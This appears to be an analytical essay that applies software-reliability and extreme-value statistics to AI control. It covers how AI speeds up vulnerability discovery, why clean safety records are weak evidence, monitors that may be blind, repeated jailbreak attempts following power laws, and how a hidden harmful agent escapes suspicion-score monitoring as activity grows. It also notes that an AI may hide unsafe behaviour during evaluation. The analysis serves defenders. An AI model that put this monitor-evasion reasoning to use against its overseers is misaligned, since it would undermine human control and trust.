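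If a product has a million bugs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being found in an hour of testing, testers find one bug every thousand hours on average. At that rate Paddy, the attacker, finds one bug in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian, the defender, would find 100,000 that year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them, but both figures are ten times too high. Brian's ten million hours of testing would find 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. Lecture slides on *Security economics* from the University of Wisconsin reuse the example with the correct numbers. The correction strengthens Anderson's point, because Brian finds 10,000 times as many bugs as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing the one Paddy found.

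Anderson added that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years. With the corrected figures, Brian has only about a 10% chance of finding it by then, and he needs 69 years to reach 50%. Meanwhile, Paddy finds a new bug every year.

Anderson considered three ways out of this problem. The first is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, though Paddy can offset this by recruiting a hundred helpers. The second is that a single repair may remove many bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) prevents a whole class of them. The third is that the developers can make the critical part of the system small enough to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this, because strict security makes work harder for application developers. Small size also doesn't guarantee that all the bugs will be found. The Wisconsin slides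 mention wu-ftp, a widely used open-source file transfer program with only about 8,000 lines of code, in which people discovered serious security flaws after ten years.

### Do people find the same flaws?

Paddy's advantage depends on the assumption that all million bugs are equally hard to find. Brian is then no more likely to find the bug Paddy found than any other. If the bugs instead follow the mix behind the k/t law, both will find the easy ones first.

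In that case, the expected number of bugs that an attacker finds and a defender misses is k × ln(1 + a/d), where a is the attacker's testing time and d is all the testing time whose results the defender has, including any from before release. Suppose the vendor tests a program for 1,000 hours and releases it, and then Paddy tests it for 1,000 hours and Brian for ten million. Brian will miss only about one in 7,000 of the bugs that Paddy finds. If the vendor had instead tested for ten million hours before release, it would already have removed the easy bugs. Paddy would find far fewer, and Brian would miss about half of them. Rediscovery (two people independently finding the same flaw) should therefore be common in new software and become rarer as the software matures.

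Ordinary faults do fit this picture. Hatton reports that about 2% of the faults in Adams's study caused most of the failures, so IBM's customers kept running into the same few, while a third of all faults were triggered so rarely that in practice they never caused a failure. An attacker who looks for those rarely triggered faults is in a position much closer to Paddy's.

Researchers have argued about whether the supply of security flaws runs out. Eric Rescorla studied public vulnerability databases in 2004 and concluded that discovery was depleting the supply very slowly, if at all. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, notes that allowing for possible bias in the data, the rate of discovery may even have been constant. If two people rarely find the same flaw, Rescorla argued, publishing and fixing one hardly slows down attackers who can find another, but it shows them how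 to break into every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

The later evidence was more encouraging. Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* (2020) describes work by Ashish Arora and others, who found that publishing flaws led vendors to fix them faster. Attacks increased at first, but reports of flaws later became rarer. A 2006 study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that people reported new flaws in the core of the OpenBSD operating system less and less often over six years. This shows that the supply of flaws can shrink under sustained attention, but not that few flaws remained, since the k/t law also predicts a falling rate with plenty of rare flaws left over.

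Flaws can also be related, so that finding one makes it easier to find the rest. Banks had used special processors to protect cash card PINs for some twenty years, but few people outside the industry had paid attention to them, so the lack of published attacks was weak evidence that they were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and according to Anderson the technology became largely ineffective.

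### AI as a bug-finder

An AI system that finds flaws can help either attackers or defenders. In his equivalence result, Anderson proved that under the standard assumptions, access to a program's source code helps both sides equally. If something makes bugs five times easier to find, attackers and defenders both find them five times faster, and the effects cancel. AI tools that are equally good for everyone should also leave the balance unchanged, because multiplying a and d by the same number doesn't change the result of the formula above.

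The result holds only while the supply of ever rarer bugs is effectively endless. In the example of Paddy and Brian, where the number of bugs is finite and all are equally hard to find, a tool that speeds up both sides changes the outcome, and which side it helps depends on how powerful the tool is.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian finds any given bug | Bugs Paddy finds and Brian misses |
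|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A moderately good tool helps Paddy, because he finds many more bugs while Brian is still far from finding them all. With a very good tool, Brian finds nearly all of them and leaves almost none for Paddy. So the two common predictions about AI bug-finding, that it will help attackers and that it will clean up the world's software, could both come true, in that order. The outcome also depends on who gets the tool first. If only Brian has the hundredfold speed-up, Paddy finds one bug a year, and Brian has a 63% chance of having found it too.

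Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in April 2026. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. They received it through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

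This only weakly supports the hope that AI is exhausting the supply of flaws, because that requires finding them. Better exploitation mainly shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, which leaves defenders less time to repair it. Defenders were often slow to make repairs even before AI. Anderson wrote in the 2000s that most network attacks used flaws that were already public and already had a repair. He also joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that it would stop reading them, and an AI system that reports flaws faster than people can fix them creates the same problem in practice. In the arithmetic above, a flaw that Brian has found is still available to Paddy until someone repairs it.

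### New models and the clock

The k/t law also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Brady and colleagues proved what they call a version of Murphy's law, which says that testing removes as few faults as is consistent with the tests the program has passed. Faults that the tests never touched all remain, and a change in how people use the program can trigger them. Testers know that a program that has come to seem very reliable while one person uses it often shows several new faults soon after a second person takes over.

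According to Bishop and Bloomfield, when a program enters a mode of use that nobody has tried before, the faults in that mode have had effectively no testing time. Reliability therefore drops at once and has to grow again, in a saw-tooth pattern. They saw signs of this in field data from a telephone switch, the Tropico-R. Its times between failures were at one stage more than ten times longer than their bound required, but later became short again, apparently because new sites used the equipment differently.

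A stronger AI model may write kinds of code that the monitor has never scored, or take courses of action that its predecessor couldn't carry out. A control protocol's long record with the predecessor is little evidence of how well it would handle either.

Suppose developers test a protocol with k = 0.1 on 1,000 attempts before release. If they keep the same model for ten million attempts, the chance of no irreversible breach is about 40%. If they instead replace the model after every million of those attempts, and each new model has new weaknesses and starts again from 1,000 tests, the chance is 50% for each model and 0.1% for all ten. The chance is lower because the developers go through the dangerous early period ten times instead of once.

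A complete reset is the extreme case. Brady and colleagues point out that a program assembled from old and new parts keeps the benefit of past testing on the old parts. The new code then accounts for most of its failures. If each new model brings only a tenth as many new weaknesses, so that k is 0.01 for them, there is a 50% chance that these weaknesses lead to no breach across all ten models. Developers can also test each model for longer before giving it dangerous permissions. With 100,000 survivable tests instead of 1,000, and k back at 0.1, the chance of no breach across ten models rises from 0.1% to 10%.

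When new faults keep arriving at a steady rate, the hazard levels off. Brady and colleagues derived this for living things, in which mutation adds defects while selection removes them. The failure rate approaches k/t plus a constant, which is the rate at which new defects arrive. They found that this agreed well with an experiment that tracked the fitness of the bacterium *E. coli* for 10,000 generations after a change in its environment. Anderson suggests that software may reach a similar balance, with the new code in each release cancelling the gains from repairs since the last one.

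For AI control, such a floor would have the same effect as the recurring dangerous periods that Cappelen and colleagues expect. Developers could avoid this effect only if each new model introduced fewer weaknesses than the last. If k starts at 0.1 and halves with every model, and each model goes from 1,000 tests to a million attempts, the chance that no model ever causes an irreversible breach is 25%, however many models follow.

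## What a record without a breach shows

The examples so far assume values for p and k, but a company that runs a control protocol doesn't know them. It has only a record of past attempts, which usually contains no breach. A clean record of 3,000 attempts could come from a protocol that fails, on average, once in a million attempts or from one that fails once in 2,000. Doctors face the same problem when a new drug has caused no serious reactions in its first few hundred patients.

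### The rule of three

With independent attempts, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how high p could be before such a record would be surprising, and they usually count anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

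p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and for n = 3,000 it gives a limit of one in a thousand. A protocol that fails once in a thousand attempts has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a breach, so the record is fairly good evidence that p is lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that nobody had during a trial.

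An upper limit of one breach per thousand attempts is a weak guarantee for a protocol that faces a million attempts, since it allows a thousand breaches. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean attempts. A developer who wants at most a 1% risk of a breach over the next N attempts needs p, the chance of a breach per attempt, to be no higher than 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 × N clean attempts in testing beforehand.

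The n in the rule is also the number of attempts, not the number of tasks. If a coding agent has completed a million tasks and tried to cause harm in three of them, n is three, and the 95% limit on p is 63%. The rule holds only if the company would notice every breach. If it would notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### The chance that the record continues

The chance that p is below 3/n depends partly on what people had reason to believe about p before the first attempt, so the rule of three doesn't show that this chance is 95%. Bayesian statistics expresses the earlier belief as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the data.

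The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all these values, the chance of n clean attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + m clean attempts is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same integral. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more attempts will be clean, given that n already have been:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

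When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After 3,000 clean attempts, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean too, a 10% chance for the next 27,000 and a 0.3% chance for the next million.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show how much such results depend on the prior. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new one has had a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A uniform prior gives nearly the same limit, but other priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give much lower ones.

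Winkler and colleagues recommend using what doctors already know. If doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, the upper limit after 167 unharmed patients falls to 0.11%. A uniform prior is unrealistic here because it gives even odds that the agent harms more than half of all patients, and it is too pessimistic for most control protocols for the same reason. But a developer who wants to use a more favourable prior needs data on similar protocols used with similar AI systems.

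Pessimistic limits can also lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the chance that she had the disorder, which affects one baby in 250,000, was just under 2%. At the rate the three statisticians thought most reasonable, one in 14,000, it was 5.3%. A company could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm, and dismiss its first real alarm.

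### Testing for one failure in a billion

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this target is not extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, about thirty times the fleet's total.

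Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a one-in-a-billion risk of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testers would need ten billion hours of operation on average to see a failure. That would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

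Repairing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs whose failure rates had fallen steadily as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue until each program reached the target failure rate. Under that assumption, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

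Testing is more practical when a system can process inputs much faster in a test than it receives them in real use. If a system handles one input a day in use and a tester can run ten a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. AI developers can also speed up testing by running thousands of copies at once, but their customers run thousands of copies too, so the number of real attempts grows along with the number of tests.

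Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much prior confidence would be needed to make up for the missing tests. Suppose an engineer wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. In one of their examples, the engineer has to believe before testing that the chance is already 46%, because a thousand hours without failure raise it only to 50%.

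They looked for other evidence to justify such a strong prior and found none strong enough. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all eight of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the ninth is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system rather than to the system itself. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but the result is still far too weak to justify the prior.

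Regulators approved the software anyway. The 10⁻⁹ requirement excluded software faults. The industry's guidelines for aircraft software described good practice instead of setting a failure rate, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified.

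British guidelines for nuclear power did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed to be safer than that had to have other, separate safeguards. Engineers can test for this rate, since it takes only 30,000 demands without a failure. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar threshold for robots that handle objects, one failure in 10,000 items. It warns that tests in simulation may seriously underestimate the risk because the simulated world differs from the real one.

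Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, considers the aviation target a useful analogy for AI but not a number to aim for, because nobody has accident statistics for advanced AI or a clear list of the ways it can fail. An AI system may also hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. If a dangerous system would behave well in every test, it is as likely as a safe one to produce a clean record, so the record is not evidence of safety, however many tests it includes.

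### The chance that there is no flaw

The uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. This can be too pessimistic, because some systems, like Bishop and Bloomfield's very simple program, may have no dangerous flaw at all. Let q be the probability that it has none, and let p be its failure rate if it does have one. The chance of getting through n attempts without a failure is then

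q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the total never drops below q.

A clean record raises q, the probability that the protocol has no flaw, but it raises q substantially only if a flaw would probably have caused a failure by now. Suppose q starts at 90%. If a flaw would cause one failure in a thousand attempts, 3,000 clean attempts raise q to 99.5%. If it would cause one in a million, the same 3,000 attempts raise q only to 90.03%.

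Littlewood later developed this kind of reasoning with John Rushby. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains it using two kinds of probability. The aleatory probability is the true chance of a dangerous failure, and it is generally unknown. An assessor can instead calculate an epistemic probability, which reflects the available evidence. For systems with a suitable architecture, the formula for the epistemic probability is simple enough for any engineer to work out.

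How much this helps a control protocol depends on its parts. A monitoring model and a busy engineer will almost certainly miss some harmful changes, so q is close to zero for the review process. q is higher for the isolation of the coding agent's machine from the live payment system, because there may be no route between them.

### When attempts share a flaw

In the earlier example of correlated attempts, the flaw let every attempt through, but the formula above also covers flaws that let through only some. Suppose a defence has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets through one attempt in a hundred, and otherwise stops every attempt. Any given attempt then has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. The table compares this defence with one where each attempt independently has that same chance.

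| Attempts | Chance of a breach with one possible flaw | Chance of a breach with independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99.995% |

In the first case, nearly all the risk comes in the first few hundred attempts. After that, either the flaw has caused a breach or it almost certainly doesn't exist.

A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence when all the attempts depend on the same possible flaw in the defence. After 1,000 clean attempts, the chance that this defence has the flaw falls from 1% to about one in 2.3 million. If the attempts were independent and their success rate were already known, the same record would not change the estimated risk of a breach.

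A record without a breach rules out a flaw in the protocol only if the earlier attempts could have triggered that flaw. This is doubtful if those attempts were accidental and the protocol now faces an adversary, or if they came from a different model.

### A monitor that may be blind

Correlation also limits detection. Suppose a monitor normally catches half of all attempts, but has a 5% chance of being blind to everything a particular adversary does. Its average catch rate is 47.5%. If detections were independent at that rate, the chance of missing 20 attempts in a row would be 0.525^20, or about one in 400,000. The real chance is 5%, because a blind monitor misses all 20. Even after a million attempts, the chance that the monitor has caught the adversary is at most 95%.

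This makes it hard to interpret a lack of reports. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is trying to cause harm, and the monitor has reported nothing over a period in which such an agent would have made 20 attempts. A working monitor would almost certainly have caught at least one. The remaining possibilities are that the agent is harmless, which had a 90% chance at the start, and that it is harmful but the monitor cannot detect its attempts, which had a 0.5% chance. The company should lower its estimate that the agent is harmful from 10% to about 0.55%, but no further, however long the monitor goes without reporting anything.

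The company could learn more by planting harmful changes of its own. Catching one would show that the monitor can detect some harmful changes, though it may still miss the kind the agent would make. A second monitor would also help if it doesn't miss the same changes as the first.

### How mixtures produce power laws

A company that doesn't know p faces a mixture of possibilities, since its protocol could be leaky, nearly sound or anything in between. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens in such mixtures when AI models repeatedly attempt problems of varying difficulty.

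If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. But earlier experiments had found that the average over many problems improves much more slowly. It follows a power law:

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. Once most problems have been solved, the left-hand side nearly equals the average failure rate. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the failure rate by the same factor, 10^b.

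Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data from two of these experiments. In one, seven Pythia language models of different sizes made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. In the other, testers made up to 10,000 attempts to get each of several better-known models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the averages across problems or requests.

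For the largest Pythia model, the fitted curve gives an average success rate of 47% after 100 attempts and 87% after 10,000. If all 128 problems had been equally hard, the 47% would have risen to 99.8% after 1,000 attempts.

The difference comes from the hardest problems. The model soon solves the easy ones, so after k attempts most of the unsolved problems are those with p below roughly 1/k. How fast the average improves depends on how many of these there are. If the values of p are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), from the same integral that gave a clean record a 50% chance of doubling in length. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is C × p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large k is

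C × ∫ p^(b−1) × e^(−pk) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density has this form near zero.

The fitted values of b ranged from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the harmful requests. At b = 0.26, ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate by less than half. The exception was a small version of Meta's Llama 3, where the testers' failure rate fell faster than any power law. They got it to comply with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

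If a control protocol's unknown p comes from a mixture of this kind, the chance that a clean record of n attempts will grow to m attempts is about (n/m)^b. The result for software that programmers repair has the same form, with k in place of b, but here the protocol's p doesn't change. The hazard falls only because leaky protocols tend to fail early, so one that has lasted is more likely to have a low p. With b = 0.3, a clean record has a 50% chance of growing tenfold, compared with 10% under the uniform prior, where b is 1.

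This is true only if the protocol's p stays the same from one attempt to the next. If each attempt had a new p drawn from the same mixture, only the average of p would matter, and the chance of no breach would again fall exponentially with the number of attempts.

Nobody has measured b for control protocols, and the values for mathematics problems and harmful requests may not apply to them. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common in such data partly because researchers design benchmarks to include a wide range of difficulty. Even their data can't show what happens at the lowest success rates. A problem with a success rate of one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of remaining unsolved after 10,000 attempts, so it is hard to distinguish from one the model can never solve. Similarly, 10,000 attempts without a breach would do little to distinguish a control protocol that is certain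 to be breached eventually from one that never will be.

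## How strong the best of many attempts becomes

So far we have assumed or estimated p without explaining what makes it large or small. An attempt succeeds if it is strong enough to get past the defence, so p depends on how strong attempts tend to be and how much the defence can withstand. Engineers assess machine parts in the same way, comparing the loads a part will be under with the load that would break it.

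Let X be the strength of an attempt and T the threshold it has to exceed. For the coding agent, X could measure how closely a harmful change resembles an ordinary one, and T how close the resemblance must be to get past both the monitoring model and the engineer. Then p is the chance that X is greater than T, and n attempts include a breach exactly when the strongest of them exceeds T. If F(x) is the chance that a single attempt has a strength of x or less, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the strongest, M_n, does not exceed the threshold is

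P(M_n ≤ T) = F(T)^n

This is (1 − p)^n in different symbols, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to the riskiest of n queries. This form connects p to the threshold T, so developers can use it to work out how much safety they would gain by raising T, and how far they would have to raise it if attempts became a thousand times as common. Both answers depend on the tail of the distribution of strengths, which describes the rarest and strongest attempts.

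### The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem

In the 1920s Leonard Tippett was trying to make thread stronger at the British Cotton Industry Research Association when he realised that a thread's strength depends on its weakest fibre. He and the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out which distributions the extremes of a large sample can follow, and in 1943 Boris Gnedenko gave the conditions for each. Their theorem is the basis of extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random values much as the central limit theorem describes their sum.

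Let M_n be the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose there are numbers a_n > 0 and b_n for which the distribution of (M_n − b_n)/a_n approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit is not just a single fixed value. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, the limit is one of three distributions:

- Gumbel: exp(−e^(−z)), for any z
- Fréchet: exp(−z^(−α)), for z > 0
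- Weibull: exp(−(−z)^β), for z ≤ 0

Each formula gives the chance that the rescaled maximum is at most z, and α and β are positive constants. Roughly, b_n is where the maximum lies and a_n is how much it varies. The Fréchet limit applies to distributions whose tails shrink like a power of x. The Gumbel limit applies to many distributions whose tails shrink faster, such as the Gaussian (the bell curve) and the exponential. The Weibull limit applies to distributions with a finite upper end whose tails shrink like a power of the distance to that end, such as the uniform.

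The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. The number of coin tosses until the first head has none, because the maximum always moves in whole steps. Most well-known distributions do have one, but convergence can be very slow, as Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) note in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*. For a Gaussian, their leading approximation to the typical maximum is √(2 ln n), which gives 5.26 standard deviations at a million draws, whereas the level that one draw in a million exceeds is 4.75. The exact formula is therefore better when F is known. The theorem is most useful when F is unknown, because it leaves only a few possible shapes for the tail.

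### Four tails

The strength of the best of n attempts is usually close to the level that each attempt has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding. The best attempt has a 63% chance of exceeding that level, for the same reason that a million one-in-a-million attempts have a 63% chance of producing a breach. The table gives this level for four distributions.

| Distribution of strengths | One in 1,000 exceeds | One in a million exceeds | One in a billion exceeds |
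|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Gaussian, in standard deviations | 3.09 | 4.75 | 6.00 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

In the Pareto case, the chance that an attempt is stronger than x is x^(−2), for any x above 1.

Going from a thousand attempts to a million barely strengthens the best one if strengths are uniformly distributed. It makes the best attempt about 1.5 times as strong in the Gaussian case, twice as strong in the exponential case and 32 times as strong in the Pareto case. The next thousandfold increase adds less to the Gaussian maximum than the first did, adds the same amount to the exponential maximum, and multiplies the Pareto maximum by 32 again.

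### What a higher threshold buys

Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of exceeding a protocol's threshold, T, and the developers double T. If strengths are exponential, p = e^(−T), so doubling T squares p, making it one in a trillion. The chance of at least one breach then reaches 50% after 693 billion attempts instead of 693,000. With the Pareto tail, doubling T only divides p by four, and the chance reaches 50% after 2.8 million attempts.

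A bigger margin doesn't help much in the Pareto case. If the number of attempts doubles every year, a threshold ten times as high keeps the yearly risk below its old level for less than seven years. With exponential strengths, it keeps the risk below that level for about 180 years. If each increase in the threshold takes a similar amount of resources, no practical margin will last long when the distribution of strengths has a heavy tail.

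Developers could also keep raising the threshold. In the earlier examples, a hazard of 1/t at attempt t made a breach certain in the long run, while 1/t² left a 50% chance that none would ever happen. With exponential strengths, a hazard of 1/t² requires a threshold of 2 ln t, which is only 41 at the billionth attempt. With the Pareto tail, it requires a threshold of t, which is a billion at that attempt.

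With a bounded tail, a high enough defence makes p exactly zero, and the number of attempts no longer matters. Limited permissions can create such a bound. An agent with authority to refund up to $100 can't refund a million dollars in one transaction, however persuasive its reasons. It could still make 10,000 refunds of $100, so the total needs a limit too. More generally, Taleb (2020) recommends in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that people change how much extreme events can hurt them, since they can't reliably predict those events.

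Strength has no natural unit, so the same attempts can look heavy-tailed on one scale and light-tailed on another. If strength has a Pareto distribution, for example, its logarithm has an exponential distribution. How bad a tail is for the defender depends on how much effort it takes to raise the threshold. If each doubling of the threshold takes the same effort, a Pareto tail is no worse than an exponential tail would be if each added unit took the same effort.

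A heavy tail also means fewer near misses per breach, and so less warning. If strengths are exponential and one attempt in a million passes the threshold, about a thousand attempts get at least halfway to it for every one that passes. With the Pareto tail, only four do. These counts include the breach itself, so a company that learns from near misses would have about 999 per breach to learn from in the exponential case and three in the Pareto case.

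Light tails, however, offer little protection against attempts that get stronger. If a new model makes every attempt twice as strong, a breach with a one-in-a-million chance becomes only four times as likely with the Pareto tail, but a thousand times as likely with the exponential and about 8,700 times as likely with the Gaussian. A margin large enough for an enormous number of attempts from one model may therefore be far too small for its successor.

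The results above concern whether a breach happens, not how bad it is. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a toy model in which a randomly varying quantity, such as computing resources or the intensity of attacks, does no harm below a critical value. Above that value, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss grows as a power of the excess over the critical value. If the quantity has a Pareto tail with exponent 2 and the loss grows as the square of the excess, the loss has a Pareto tail with exponent 1 and an infinite average. Perrier describes the losses as Pareto-like in general, but this follows only if the varying quantity has a power-law tail. He also assumes that the largest losses need only a tiny excess, which contradicts his formula, since it makes larger losses require a larger excess. The model is not based on data. It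 illustrates how a threshold can turn moderate variation into extreme harm, but it does not show that AI systems behave this way.

### Why ordinary attempts don't reveal the tail

If a company measured the strength of many test attempts to find out which tail it faces, most of the results would be of little use, because two distributions can agree almost perfectly on 999 attempts in a thousand and differ completely on the rest. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee about those regions needs further assumptions.

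Extreme value theory supplies a fairly mild one. Above a high enough level u, most common distributions have nearly the same form, with a scale σ and a shape γ. The shape is positive for heavy tails, zero for light ones such as the exponential, and negative for tails with a finite end. If one attempt in a thousand exceeds u, the level that one in a million exceeds is about

u + (σ/γ) × (1000^γ − 1)

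which becomes u + 6.9σ when γ is zero.

Suppose a company tests 100,000 attempts and fits this formula to the strongest hundred. Even if the assumption holds exactly, a hundred values determine γ only to within about 0.2 either way, so if the best estimate is zero, the true value could easily be −0.2 or 0.2. If the defence fails whenever an attempt exceeds u + 5σ, the same test results are compatible with it never failing (γ = −0.2) and with it failing about once in 32,000 attempts (γ = 0.2). The company could reduce the error by including more values, but the extra ones would come from closer to the middle, where the formula fits less well.

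The tests may also miss a whole category of attempt. Suppose nearly all attempts have Gaussian strengths, and one in a billion of these exceeds the threshold of six standard deviations. Suppose also that one attempt in a million is of another kind, with the Pareto tail from the table. There is a 90% chance that 100,000 tests include no attempts of this second kind, yet such attempts make a breach about 30 times as likely. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that forecasts from small test sets underestimated the worst case on toxic prompts for all eleven language models tested.

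A heavy-tailed distribution can produce unremarkable values for a long time before a single extreme value reveals its heavy tail. Taleb compares this to judging character, where a criminal can pass for an honest person more easily than the reverse. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed, and at least two of its partners called the loss a ten-standard-deviation event. The chance of a value that high is about one in 10^23 under a Gaussian, but one in 203 under the power law that Taleb uses for comparison. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure that the distribution was Gaussian should therefore have abandoned that belief after one such event.

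Seeing no extreme values is evidence only against tails that would probably have produced one by now. Taleb's power law, for example, has only a 0.7% chance of producing a thousand values with none above ten standard deviations, so such a record would be strong evidence against it.

Knowing how a system works can therefore be worth more than additional tests. Engelke and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where AI models trained on past data handle record-breaking weather worse than models built on physics. Similarly, a company that knows two machines are not connected has a reason to believe in a bound that no number of tests could provide. Navaie argues that average performance is a poor summary of risk when losses have a long tail, and he thinks AI safety has to deal with distributions that are fat-tailed, sparsely sampled and partly adversarial.

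### The most suspicious of many actions

The same mathematics applies to detection. Suppose a monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and the company investigates any action that scores above an alarm threshold A. A hidden wrongdoer who takes n harmful actions escapes investigation only if the highest-scoring one is at or below A. The chance of this is F(A)^n, where F(A) is now the probability that a single harmful action scores at or below A. Repetition works against the wrongdoer because the highest score tends to rise with n, and it rises fastest if the scores have a heavy tail.

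But honest activity produces extreme scores too. An engineer who fixes an urgent fault at three in the morning may look more suspicious than most intruders, and the strangest example of honest work becomes more extreme as the amount of work grows. If the company can handle only a fixed number of false alarms, it has to raise A as activity grows.

Suppose that scores for honest actions are Gaussian, that harmful actions score three standard deviations higher on average with the same spread, and that the company accepts one false alarm a day.

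| Honest actions a day | Alarm threshold | Chance of catching a harmful action | Harmful actions needed for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% | 2 |
| 1 million | 4.75 | 4% | about 17 |
| 1 billion | 6.00 | 0.14% | about 510 |

A wrongdoer who needs only ten harmful actions will probably be caught in the small company but will probably escape in the larger ones. The effect is greater if honest scores have a heavy tail. With the earlier Pareto distribution, an action that scores 100 stands out among a thousand honest ones, whose highest score is typically about 32. Among a million honest actions, about a hundred score above 100. As activity grows, the company must raise the threshold unless it hires investigators at the same rate or improves the monitor.

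Detection can also use more than the highest scores. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study how to tell whether a small fraction of many measurements comes from a shifted distribution. One of their examples is covert radio communication that slightly raises the power at a few unknown frequencies. Their method builds on an idea from the statistician John Tukey. He told of a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. The method compares the number of measurements above a given level with the number expected by chance, and does this at many levels.

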